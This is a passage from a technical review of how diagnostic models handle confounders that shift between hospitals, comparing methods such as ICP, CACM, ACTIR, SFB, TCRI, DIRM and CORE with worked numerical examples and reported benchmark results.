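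The comparison works only if few mechanisms change at once. If every pair of hospitals differed in both P(Y) and P(Z | Y), both directions would score 6, and if nothing differed, both would score 0. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, make the same point about methods that compare sites. Small samples can also hide real differences. The difference between A and B in the share of ill patients with portable scans has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of 5 points.

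A hidden common cause complicates the picture. The next table shows what usually happens when one mechanism changes.

| Link | What changes | P(Y) | P(Z) | P(Y \| Z) | P(Z \| Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y → Z | P(Y) | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Y → Z | P(Z \| Y) | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Z → Y | P(Z) | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Z → Y | P(Y \| Z) | changes | same | changes | changes |
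| Y ← S → Z | P(S) | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Y ← S → Z | P(Z \| S) | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Y ← S → Z | P(Y \| S) | changes | same | changes | changes |

A stable P(Y) or P(Z) can come from a causal link or from a common cause. For example, frailty could produce the counts at B and C exactly if 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones are frail at both hospitals. B would give a portable scan to 68% of frail patients and 37% of the others, while C, where the choice of scanner depends more on frailty, would give one to 87.5% of frail patients and 12.5% of the others. The stable P(Z | Y) at A and B is better evidence that pneumonia affects the choice of scanner.

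Even that evidence depends on how researchers selected the patients. Suppose A and B had identical patient populations, but researchers collected 400 ill patients at A and 200 at B, then filled the rest of each sample with healthy patients. P(Z | Y) would be the same at both hospitals whatever the link between Y and Z, so comparing the hospitals would provide no evidence of its direction.

Karlsson and Krijthe let every mechanism change at once, but assume the changes are independent. If the scanner causes pneumonia, hospitals with many portable scans should not systematically have a higher risk of pneumonia for each type of scan. If pneumonia causes the choice of scanner, hospitals with more pneumonia should not systematically choose scanners differently. They prove that both patterns can fail only when there is a hidden common cause. In the earlier example, a fall in the share of frail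 patients lowered both the share of portable scans and the risk of pneumonia after a portable scan.

In simulations and in tests based on records of twins, the method was usually right, especially when the confounding was strong. But it needs many sites, and its independence assumption is doubtful for hospitals. A poor hospital may have both sicker patients and older equipment, and this correlation would look like the effect of a common cause acting on individual patients.

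An experiment would be more informative. Suppose hospital A assigned scanners at random for a month. If pneumonia still followed in 52% of portable and 28% of fixed scans, the scanner would be a cause. If it followed in 40% of both, the scanner would not be a cause, but the other three links would remain possible. Reddy and Balasubramanian turn such comparisons into a measure of confounding,

1 − exp(−min(D₁, D₂)),

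where D₁ is the divergence between P(Y | Z) and P(Y | do(Z)), and D₂ the divergence between P(Z | Y) and P(Z | do(Y)). If one variable causes the other and nothing confounds them, one divergence is zero, and so is the measure. Calculating it requires data in which something has intervened on each variable in turn. That is feasible for scanners but not for pneumonia, except indirectly, for example through vaccination.

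### Inferring the type of link for CACM

CACM can't choose its penalty until someone states the type of link. Kaur and colleagues suggest two tests that can sometimes supply it for a confounder associated with the label:

1. If Y ⊥ E given Z, the association comes from selection.
2. If that fails but X ⊥ E given Z and Y, the label causes the confounder.
3. If both fail, the two share a hidden cause.

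The tests assume a graph in which the features C cause the label Y and the site E affects the confounder Z. Under selection, the path from site to label is E → Z → inclusion ← Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. If the label causes the confounder, the path is E → Z ← Y. Conditioning on the collider Z opens this path, so the first test fails, but conditioning on both Z and Y separates the site from the features. With a common cause S, the path is E → Z ← S → Y ← C. Conditioning on Z and Y opens the path at both colliders, so the second test fails too.

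Kaur and colleagues assume that the data include every attribute and that all confounders associated with the label have the same type of link to it. They also assume that the site is unrelated to the features that cause the label. If one hospital sees more severe pneumonia than another, the site is associated with both the label and the image through severity. Both tests then fail under every type of link, and the procedure would always report a common cause. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that data can't distinguish the types of link in this case, so the user has to supply them. Their photographs of toys are an example, because each site had different toys.

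The procedure can make two other mistakes. A confounder that causes the label through a stable P(Y | Z) passes the first test and would be classified as selection, because Kaur and colleagues exclude such confounders from the start. Selection fails the first test if the inclusion rule differs between sites, as it does in the synthetic data they made to represent selection. If it then passes the second test, the procedure wrongly classifies the link as the label causing the confounder. That mistake is harmless for CACM, which uses the same penalty for both links.

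In diagnosis from images, the second test is the same as the stable-mechanism assumption, X ⊥ E given Y and Z. This holds for all four links, so the test can't distinguish a common cause from Y → Z. But the conditional penalty is right for every link in such tasks, so using CACM doesn't require telling these two apart.

### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016 to find the direct causes of a target variable. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*. ICP tests whether each subset of the candidate causes has the same relation to the target at every site, then keeps only the candidates that appear in every passing subset. If the target's own mechanism is stable, the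 true set of causes should pass, so a candidate that appears in every passing subset must be a cause, barring errors in the tests.

With one candidate cause, ICP tests two subsets, the empty set and the candidate itself. In an example with data from hospitals A and B, the target is scanner type (Z) and the candidate is pneumonia (Y). The empty set fails because P(Z) differs between the hospitals, and pneumonia passes because P(Z | Y) does not, so ICP identifies pneumonia as a cause of scanner choice. If hospital C is added and has a different policy for choosing scanners, neither subset passes. ICP then gives no answer, even though the data from A and B still contain the evidence that pneumonia is a cause.

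In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note that ICP limits the probability of selecting a false cause to a chosen level, but often selects no causes at all if the sites do not differ in enough ways. Even unlimited data from the same sites would not solve this problem.

The number of subsets is another limit. Three candidates have 8 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general, even for linear prediction at two sites. Suppose we know exactly how d variables vary together at each site, and how each varies with Y. Let β⁽ᵉ'ˢ⁾ be the coefficients of the best linear predictor of Y at site e that uses only the variables in S. The question is whether some set S satisfies

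β⁽¹'ˢ⁾ = β⁽²'ˢ⁾ ≠ 0.

The theorem is that this question is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The question is still hard, in a slightly weaker sense, when there is guaranteed to be a "maximum" invariant set, meaning one where any variables that could improve on its predictions have coefficients that differ between the sites.

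The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Each clause lists three statements, at least one of which must be true, and the task is to satisfy all the clauses. Each clause has seven acceptable combinations of true and false. Gu and colleagues create one variable for each combination and one more overall, so a puzzle with k clauses becomes a prediction problem with 7k + 1 variables. Every invariant set in this problem corresponds to exactly one solution of the puzzle. Approximating the coefficients doesn't make the problem easier, because finding them within a relative error of 1/(20d) would also solve the puzzle.

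This worst-case result hardly matters to a hospital that records age, sex and scanner type, but it matters more for a search through hundreds of laboratory values. Even a large problem is easy if the true causes are uncorrelated with each other at every site, because one can then test the variables one at a time.

### Evidence from outside the data

Time order can rule out some causal links. Melanoma can't change a patient's age, so when age is the confounder, the label does not cause it. When the scanner is the confounder, the order of entries in the record is misleading, because doctors record the diagnosis after the scan but the patient was often ill before it. The date of the first symptoms is more useful. If they began before anyone ordered the scan, the scanner did not cause them.

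Knowing how the data arose can rule out some possible links, but people can interpret the same facts differently. In a collection of satellite images labelled by land use, some regions are over-represented for certain labels because data there were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues classify this as a common cause, arguing that nobody chose a region because of its label. The over-representation could also count as selection, which would require a different penalty in their main graph.

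The skin-image archive used by Nguyen and colleagues has both problems. They suspect that the link between melanoma and the lesion's location is only spurious, and their causal graph marks uncertain links with two-headed arrows. A lesion does not move when it becomes malignant, so the label does not cause the location. But some parts of the body get more sun, which would make location a cause of melanoma. A patient's sex may influence both where lesions appear and how dangerous they are, which would make it a common cause. Patients may also have harmless lesions on the face photographed more often than those on the back, which would be selection. All three explanations are clinically plausible, and several may be true at once.

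Selection may also affect the link between melanoma and age. Melanomas make up 40.4% of one set of images from Barcelona and 2.4% of the other, and 14.2% and 0.9% of the two sets from Vienna. Differences this large within one city probably come mostly from how lesions entered the archive. If lesions were selected only by diagnosis, the odds ratio for melanoma between old and young patients would not change, and correcting for overall prevalence would be enough. If archivists preferred certain combinations, such as melanomas in young patients, the odds ratio would change too. A written sampling rule might be more useful than another thousand images, because it would show which of these happened.

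Language models are a newer source of suggestions. Kabus and colleagues asked an open-weight model which of two invented patients a third resembled more, and inferred from its answers how strongly it associated pairs of clinical measurements. They repeated the questions for three described populations per disease and applied ICP to the results, which produced a small set of candidate causes for lung disease and multiple sclerosis. These candidates are hypotheses for a clinician to check, because they describe regularities in the model's answers rather than in patients.

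### Choosing a method without knowing the link

If the link remains unknown, one can compare methods by their worst-case accuracy or their regret. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all the situations considered possible. Regret is the accuracy a method loses compared with the best choice for the situation that occurs. The table gives the regret, in percentage points, for the worked example with the hazy patch. "Rely on Z" is the scanner rule, "discard Z" is the sign rule, and "adjust" is prevalence adjustment with the new site's exact P(Y | Z).

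| New site | Rely on Z | Discard Z | Adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link unchanged | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Link gone | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Link reversed | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Y → Z, and only 10% of patients are ill | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 80 | 15 | 0 |

Adjustment has no regret under any link between Y and Z, but only if it uses up-to-date values of P(Y | Z). With the training site's values, it would have the same regret as relying on Z.

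A small sample is enough to avoid this. Suppose the hospital diagnoses 20 patients with each type of scan and uses the observed shares. Its expected regret, calculated from the binomial distribution, is below 3 percentage points whatever the true shares are. In this example, 40 diagnoses therefore help the hospital more than knowing the direction of the link.

If no such information is available, the choice depends on how far the link might move. As in the discussion of balancing, suppose half of all patients have a portable scan, and a share q of those patients and 1 − q of the others are ill. The scanner rule's accuracy is then q, so it beats the sign rule on average if the expected value of q is above 80%.

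The two criteria can disagree. Suppose the hospital is sure that q lies between 75% and 90%. The worst-case criterion favours discarding Z, which guarantees 80% accuracy instead of 75%. Regret favours relying on Z, which loses at most 5 points compared with the better choice, while discarding Z can lose 10. If q might fall below 70%, both criteria favour discarding Z. Regret seems the better criterion when a small loss is tolerable, and the worst case seems better when the model would be dangerous below some level of accuracy.

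Knowing the direction of the link helps only together with knowing what has changed. A hospital gains little from knowing only that the link is causal, because a new policy could still weaken or reverse the association.

There are also options between relying on Z and discarding it. Gu and colleagues use the example of telling cows from camels when 95% of the animals are on their usual background, grass or sand, at one training site and 70% at another. A strictly invariant model drops the background, which is a loss at any new site where more than half the animals are on their usual one. Their method instead minimises

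average squared error + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ |βⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j and wⱼ measures how much the best prediction from that variable varies between sites. With γ = 0 this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ grows, the unstable variables lose influence, and under suitable conditions only the invariant ones remain. The user still has to choose γ, which amounts to a guess about how different the new site will be.

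### Several confounders with different links

CACM gives each confounder its own penalty and adds the penalties together. Kaur and colleagues tested this on data with two attributes, one that the label influenced and one that varied independently of it. The table shows accuracy at the test site, measured for Waterbirds as accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Digits: colour and rotation | Toys: lighting and viewing angle | Waterbirds: background and weather |
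|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.2% | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| Best other method | 49.3% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| CACM | 54.1% | 69.6% | 70.5% |

Treating each attribute according to its link helped. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the two penalties on the toy images, accuracy fell to 65.1%, about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy on the digits was still low, given that guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. On Waterbirds, CACM had information about the weather in each image and the other methods did not. When Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods this information, using background and weather together to define the sites, the best reached only 57.7%.

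Prevalence adjustment can handle a mix of causal and spurious links without identifying which are which, but the number of groups grows quickly as confounders are added. Ten age bands, two sexes and the skin-image archive's eight body locations make 160 groups, each with its own prevalence. That is far too many for a new clinic to estimate separately from a hundred diagnoses.

Partial knowledge of the links is useful here. If the clinic trusts that age affects melanoma the same way everywhere, it can keep the odds ratios for age from the training data and estimate only the overall prevalence. If it distrusts the association between location and melanoma, it can balance the training data on location within each age group so that the model does not learn that association. The clinic then estimates one number instead of 160, but its predictions will be wrong if the effect of age also differs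 from that in the training data.

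## What if the confounder is unrecorded or the inputs are produced differently?

Balancing and prevalence adjustment normally need a recorded confounder, and prevalence adjustment also needs P(X | Y, Z) to be the same at every site. Real data may meet neither condition, as the unrecorded cameras in the skin-image archive suggest.

### An omitted confounder

Suppose that heart failure (W) also affects X-rays, because fluid in the lungs can look like the hazy patch of pneumonia, and that no hospital records it. Even if P(X | Y, Z, W) is the same everywhere, prevalence adjustment relies on an average over W:

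P(X | Y, Z, E) = Σ_w P(X | Y, Z, w) · P(w | Y, Z, E).

The last factor can differ between sites. Suppose that, among patients with a portable scan, a patch appears in 80% of those with pneumonia, whether or not they have heart failure. Among those without pneumonia, it appears in 60% of patients with heart failure and 10% of patients without it.

| Patients with a portable scan | Training hospital | New hospital |
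|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, if pneumonia | 40% | 80% |
| Heart failure, if no pneumonia | 20% | 60% |
| Patch, if pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Patch, if no pneumonia | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a patch | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that 30% of these patients at the new hospital have pneumonia, and that the hospital knows this exactly. CoPA multiplies the odds of 30:70 by the old likelihood ratio of 4, which gives a patient with a patch a 63% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 46%. The model therefore diagnoses pneumonia in everyone with a patch and is right for 66% of all these patients, whereas calling everyone healthy would be right for 70%.

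A better estimate of the prevalence can't help, because the error is in the likelihood ratio. EM would add a second error by putting the prevalence at 53%. It also added a second error when a hospital processed its images differently.

If the hospitals recorded heart failure, the adjustment could treat it as a second confounder, and accuracy would rise to 72%. GPA's placeholder for missing values can't replace those records, because the network needs the confounder's values during training. Heart failure would bias the adjustment even if it had no association with pneumonia at either hospital, as long as it was more common at one of them. An omitted variable is harmless only if it doesn't affect the image, or if its distribution among patients with the same diagnosis and scanner type is the same everywhere.

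### A new scanner

Recording more variables solves the heart-failure problem because the process that produces the image has not changed. A new scanner does change that process. Suppose a hospital replaces its portable machine with one that takes blurrier images, but the records still list the scanner type as "portable". A patch is now visible in only 50% of ill patients, and still in 20% of healthy ones.

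If half the patients are ill, the sign rule's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. A model given the correct prevalence assigns patients without a patch a 20% chance of illness, when the true figure is 38%. Because 35% of the images show patches, EM would estimate that only 25% of the patients are ill.

Recording the new machine as a separate value of Z doesn't fix this either, since the training data contain no images with that value. The hospital needs some images from the new machine for patients whose diagnoses are known. With 50 ill patients, it could estimate how often the patch is visible, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

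A hospital that changes its scanning protocol can become a new site even if its patients stay the same. In the Japanese brain-scan collection SRPBS, four institutions each supplied two batches of scans made under different protocols, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated each batch as a separate site in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*.

### Using several sites in place of a recorded confounder

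If the link between the label and an unrecorded confounder differs across training sites, the differences show which features are unstable. Three methods use these differences to split the input into a stable and an unstable part, without anyone having to specify the confounder.

**ACTIR** (anti-causal transportable and invariant representation) is the method Jiang and Veitch propose in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*. It learns a stable predictor g(X), the same for all sites, and a set of unstable features h(X). The prediction at site e, in log-odds, is

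f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X),

where M_e is a set of weights for that site. In the worked example, g would respond to the patch and h to the scanner, and M_e would be positive where portable scans go with illness and negative where the link has reversed.

ACTIR is meant for the anti-causal setting described earlier, in which sites differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of the label and the confounder. It also assumes that the stable features do not affect the unstable ones. Under these assumptions g(X) ⊥ h(X) given Y. Testing for full independence is difficult, so ACTIR penalises departures from a weaker condition,

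E[g(X) · (h(X) − E[h(X) | Y])] = 0,

which means that the two parts are uncorrelated, on average over the labels. This condition doesn't guarantee the right split, as Jiang and Veitch acknowledge. At a new site, a hospital can use g alone, or fit the weights M_e with a few labelled cases.

**Stable Feature Boosting (SFB)** fits the correction without labels. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, define a feature as stable if P(Y | feature) is the same at every site. They assume that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each site. The stable predictor must also do better than chance and be calibrated. SFB then adapts to the new site in four steps:

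1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabelled case a provisional label Ŷ, in the form of a probability.
2. Train a classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features.
3. Correct that classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. Add its log-odds to those of the stable predictor and subtract the log-odds of the overall prevalence, which both include.

The correction in step 3 is

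P(Y = 1 | U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where U stands for the unstable features and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of healthy and ill patients whose provisional label is right. SFB can estimate both from the stable predictor's own probabilities.

Suppose the link has reversed at the new site, so only 10% of patients with a portable scan are ill. The provisional probability of illness is 80% with a patch and 20% without, so ε₀ = ε₁ = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Of the portable scans, 26% show a patch, and their average provisional label is 0.356. The correction gives (0.356 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 0.10, the true prevalence. In the earlier example, EM started from the same 35.6% and needed many rounds to get close to the true prevalence.

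However, SFB's definition of a stable feature is a weakness in diagnosis when prevalence differs between sites. The chance of illness given a patch changes with prevalence, so the patch is not stable in SFB's sense and the provisional labels are wrong. SFB therefore suits changes in the link between the label and the confounder better than changes in prevalence. The blurrier scanner would also cause SFB to make errors.

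In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) separate the two parts using a condition called **target conditioned representation independence (TCRI)**. They train one predictor on the stable part for all sites and a separate predictor for each site on both parts, which pushes the network to keep all the useful information. A penalty makes the two parts independent given the label within each site. This independence would still hold if the two parts swapped places, but the shared predictor has to work at every training site, which favours putting the patch in the stable part.

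| Method | Use of the unstable part | What it needs from the new site |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIR | Linear correction, fitted again at each site | A few labelled cases, or nothing if it uses only the stable part |
| SFB | Classifier trained on provisional labels | Unlabelled inputs |
| TCRI | Training only | Nothing |

### Tests of ACTIR and SFB

Both papers used artificial data in which a stable feature agrees with the label in 75% of cases. In the first data set, the label causes both features. The unstable feature agrees with the label in 95% of cases at one training site, 70% at the other and 10% at the test site. In the second data set, the stable feature causes the label and also directly affects the unstable feature, which breaks the independence that ACTIR and SFB assume. The table gives accuracy at the test site, where using both features correctly would give 90%.

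| Method | Label causes both features | Stable feature affects the unstable one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| ACTIR, no data from the test site | 74.8% | 43.5% |
| ACTIR, ten labelled cases | 89.3% | 64.2% |
| SFB, unlabelled cases | 89.2% | 88.6% |

ACTIR failed on the second data set, as its theory predicts, but SFB's success there is harder to explain. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the assumption was only weakly violated at the test site, or that SFB can work under a weaker one.

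On coloured MNIST, ten labelled cases raised ACTIR's accuracy from 70.3% to 85.3%, and SFB reached 88.1% without labels. Gains were smaller on PACS, which has images in four styles. Adaptation added two to three points to SFB's accuracy on each style, and ACTIR did worse than ordinary training on sketches (62.1% against 65.4%). Jiang and Veitch suspect that the three training styles, which all have colour, were not varied enough to teach the model to do without colour. The same would apply if the training scanners all shared a property that a new scanner lacked.

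Camelyon17 is closer to that case. It contains tissue images from five hospitals that prepared and scanned their slides differently, and the task is to detect tumours. Jiang and Veitch trained on three hospitals and tested on another. Without any adaptation, ACTIR reached 77.7%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training and 71.6% for IRM. But Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly on this data set after proper tuning. ACTIR's seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that splitting features helps when hospitals produce images differently.

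### When ordinary training is enough

Salaudeen and Koyejo divide causal graphs into "easy" ones, where ordinary training gives a predictor that works at every site, and "hard" ones, where the model has to identify the stable features. A graph is hard if the unstable features add information about the label once the stable ones are known.

In their easy example, the severity of an illness affects both the length of a hospital stay and the risk of readmission. Length of stay predicts readmission only because it reflects severity, so a model given the severity gains nothing from length of stay. In the hard graphs, the label causes the unstable feature. For instance, the spread of a disease depends on vaccination and causes coughing. Coughing remains informative even when the vaccination rate is known, so a model trained in the ordinary way will use it, even though the link between coughing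 and the disease changes with the season.

Diagnosis from images belongs with the hard graphs, because the image patch does not fully determine whether the patient is ill and knowing the scanner adds information. The easy case also stops being easy if the data contain only a rough measure of severity, because length of stay then becomes informative again.

Salaudeen and Koyejo tested TCRI on two data sets they consider hard and one they consider easy. The hard ones were coloured MNIST and a version of PACS in which the style of an image was correlated with its label in opposite directions at two of the sites. The easy one was Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations. They held out each site in turn. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by accuracy at the worst site.

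| Method | Coloured MNIST | Modified PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.6 / 10.0 | 57.2 / 31.2 | 44.2 / 35.1 |
| IRM | 51.7 / 9.9 | 54.7 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 32.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 / 9.9 | 58.5 / 37.7 | 47.8 / 39.9 |
| TCRI | 59.6 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 62.3 | 49.2 / 40.4 |

TCRI has a large lead at the worst site on both hard data sets, but part of it may come from how Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the settings. For the other methods they used accuracy on held-out data from the training sites, which favours models that use colour, while for TCRI they could check the independence condition instead. TCRI still led when they chose every method's settings with data from the test site, and its worst-site accuracy on coloured MNIST rose to 65.7%. Ordinary training was not the best choice on Terra Incognita, even though that data set was labelled "easy", because group DRO beat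 it by more than three points.

### Hidden causes of both the features and the label

In the cases so far, the stable features have been safe to use as they are. But when features cause the label, a hidden variable may affect both, and a feature's effect on the label then differs from its value for predicting the label.

Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug (X) to sicker patients, and the drug prolongs the hospital stay (Y). Nobody records severity (H). Measured as deviations from the average,

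X = H + A and Y = X + H,

where A is variation in the dose that has nothing to do with severity, and H and A are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, because one more unit of the drug adds one unit to the stay. The least-squares coefficient is 1.5, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors.

| Site | Causal (1 × dose) | Compromise (1.25 × dose) | Least squares (1.5 × dose) |
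|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Variance of severity rises to 4 | 4 | 2.31 | 1.25 |
| Doctors assign doses at random, with variance 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |

The causal predictor is best when doctors change how they choose doses, but least squares is best when the patients change. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, describe this as an inherent trade-off.

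They also show how to find the causal predictor from several sites without observing the hidden variable. The least-squares coefficient β makes the average of X · (Y − βX) zero, because this average is proportional to the derivative of the error. For the causal coefficient, the average is not zero, because the dose is correlated with the hidden severity, but under their assumptions it is the same at every site. In the example, the average is 2(1 − β) + 1 at a site where A has variance 1 and 3(1 − β) + 1 at a site where A has variance 2, so the two are equal only when β = 1. This works because the sites differ in A. If they also differed in the variance of H, the averages would no longer match at β = 1.

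Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), minimises

average error + λ · variance of the derivative between sites.

With λ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches the causal solution. In simulated data with a hidden confounder, the true effects of two features on the label were 0 and 1. Least squares estimated them as 0.91 and −1.02, IRM estimated them as 0.75 and −0.76, and requiring equal derivatives gave 0.01 and 0.95.

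Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, reach a similar compromise for linear predictors trained at two sites. As their parameter γ increases from 0, the coefficients move from pooled least squares towards the point where the derivatives at the two sites are equal. They prove that the predictor for each γ has the lowest worst-case error over a set of possible new sites, and that this set grows with γ. The set contains sites that differ from the training average in the same directions as the training sites differ from each other. The proof assumes only finite variances and does not require a causal graph.

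The limit for large γ is therefore robust in a defined sense, but it gives the causal effects only under further conditions. The expected label given its causes must be a linear function of them that is the same at every site. For each feature, the average product of that feature and the part of the label its causes leave unexplained must be the same at both sites. The sites must also differ enough to determine all the coefficients. In an example from Berarducci and colleagues, there is a hidden confounder and the second site also shifts the label directly. The true effects are 1 and 0, but the limit is 0.44 and −0.92.

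A test of the method used measurements from single cells to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions. With all the training cells, least squares had a lower error than the regularised predictor for about 75% of the test interventions, though mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells from each training set, that share fell to 23%, and the regularised predictor avoided some of the largest errors that least squares made.

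Berarducci and colleagues attribute the reversal to the imprecision of least squares in small samples. Many of the test interventions also resembled the training data, which favours least squares when there are enough cells to estimate it well. In the full sample, the γ-based method may have been at a further disadvantage because their procedure chooses γ for stability between the training sites rather than for low prediction error.

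### Removing covariate effects site by site

Researchers who have recorded a confounder often try to subtract its effect from the input before training. This can introduce a new bias if the effect differs between sites.

Wang and colleagues studied this in functional brain scans, where the input is the strength of the connections between brain regions, measured by how closely their activity rises and falls together. A common approach fits one regression to all sites and subtracts the estimated effects of age, sex and head motion. The quantity of interest is the diagnostic contrast, the average difference in a connection between people with and without a disorder. They prove that, in a linear model, the contrast after pooled removal at site e is

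true contrast + (effect of the covariate at e − pooled effect) × (difference in the covariate between the groups at e).

For example, suppose a connection strengthens by 0.02 per year of age at one site and not at all at another, and the pooled estimate is 0.01. If patients at the first site are five years older than the controls, subtracting the pooled estimate leaves 0.01 per year uncorrected, which produces a false contrast of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. In the autism data, the ten strongest positive contrasts that Wang and colleagues report range from 0.047 to 0.076, so an error of this size could look like a sign of autism. The error disappears if the two groups have the same average age at each site, or if age has the same effect everywhere.

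Their method, CORE, estimates the covariate effects separately at each training site. The regression includes the diagnosis so that subtracting the effect of age does not also remove part of the disease's effect. CORE then keeps the connections whose contrasts have a consistent direction across sites. For an unseen site, it uses a weighted average of the training sites' corrections, with more weight on sites that agree with the others. This average is an approximation and can't remove a constant shift caused by the new site's own scanner.

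Wang and colleagues tested CORE on four collections with ten sites each. They held out one site at a time, used two others to choose settings, and trained on the remaining seven.

| Collection | Disorder | People | CORE | Best other method | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | Autism | 435 | 64.8% | 60.9% | 55.5% |
| REST-meta-MDD | Depression | 1,596 | 64.5% | 58.5% | 54.2% |
| SRPBS | Depression | 968 | 87.3% | 85.2% | 67.8% |
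| ABCD | ADHD | 425 | 66.1% | 64.4% | 59.1% |

CORE had the highest average accuracy in every collection, but its results varied widely between held-out sites, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 points. Besides treating covariates differently from the other methods, it tracks how connections change during a scan and weights them separately for each person. Replacing site-wise removal with pooled removal, while leaving the rest of CORE unchanged, lowered performance in all four collections, which is more direct evidence that site-wise removal helps.

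The high accuracy on SRPBS calls for some caution because eight of its ten "sites" come from just four institutions that each supplied two batches. When Wang and colleagues held out one of these batches, the other was still available for training or for choosing settings. This tests whether a model works under a new protocol at a familiar institution, which is easier than working at a new hospital.

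## Why does ordinary training often match causal methods on real data?

Causal methods did best in tests such as coloured MNIST, where researchers decided how the link between label and confounder would change. On data not altered in this way, ordinary training has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven image data sets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best algorithms across all the data sets. In the 2021 conference version, the average accuracy of ordinary training also beat earlier published results, even with the best competitor chosen separately for each data set. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation,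 not better algorithms.

DomainBed compared algorithms that had to find stable features by themselves. It left open whether causal knowledge would help if someone supplied it.

### Do models transfer better if they use only causes?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each column in their data had a clear meaning, such as age or education, so they could use published research to judge how each feature relates to the label. The table shows how they grouped the 25 features for predicting diabetes.

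| Group | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 features) | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex |
| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Affects the label or plausibly does, even if the label may also affect it | Obesity, diet, mental health |
| Anti-causal (6) | The label almost certainly affects it | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke |

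They trained standard models and domain-generalisation methods on each group of features. They tried 50 settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training sites. They then measured accuracy at a new site and the shift gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the new site and the training sites. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy at both the training sites and the new site, within error bars. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of models using only causal features. Hospital mortality was the only task where causal features had the smaller drop, and there the model simply predicted the most common label.

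In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to causal features almost always predicted the most common label, which shows that four or five causes are often too few to predict from. The accuracy of such a model at a new site is just that label's share there, so we can't use it to judge whether causal relationships are stable. The conclusions were the same with balanced accuracy.

Anti-causal features alone did no better at the training sites than always guessing the same label. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy at the new site in all five tasks that had them, a result Nastl and Hardt call astounding. This may be because evidence too weak to change a prediction alone can change it when combined with other evidence. For example, if the odds of diabetes are 1:6 and high blood pressure triples them to 1:2, the best guess is still "no diabetes". If obesity triples them again to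 3:2, the best guess becomes "diabetes".

Eight tasks had enough training sites to test IRM, risk extrapolation and three other causal methods. None improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms for finding causes did little better. ICP returned a cause in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which tests for independences in the data, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and these included the number of weeks worked as a cause of unemployment.

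These results count against restricting a model to causes of the label, which is different from training it to ignore a confounder. In diagnosis from X-rays, the hazy patch is an effect of the disease, so a model restricted to causes could not use the image. The sign rule from the worked example also relies on an effect, but it is still stable.

"Causal" feature selection can mean two things. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that keeps only causes of the outcome and another that keeps its Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all others uninformative about the outcome. In a graph, this set contains the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket of pneumonia would include both the image and the scanner, so selecting features this way would not remove the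 shortcut.

### Were the features classed correctly, and were the shifts too mild?

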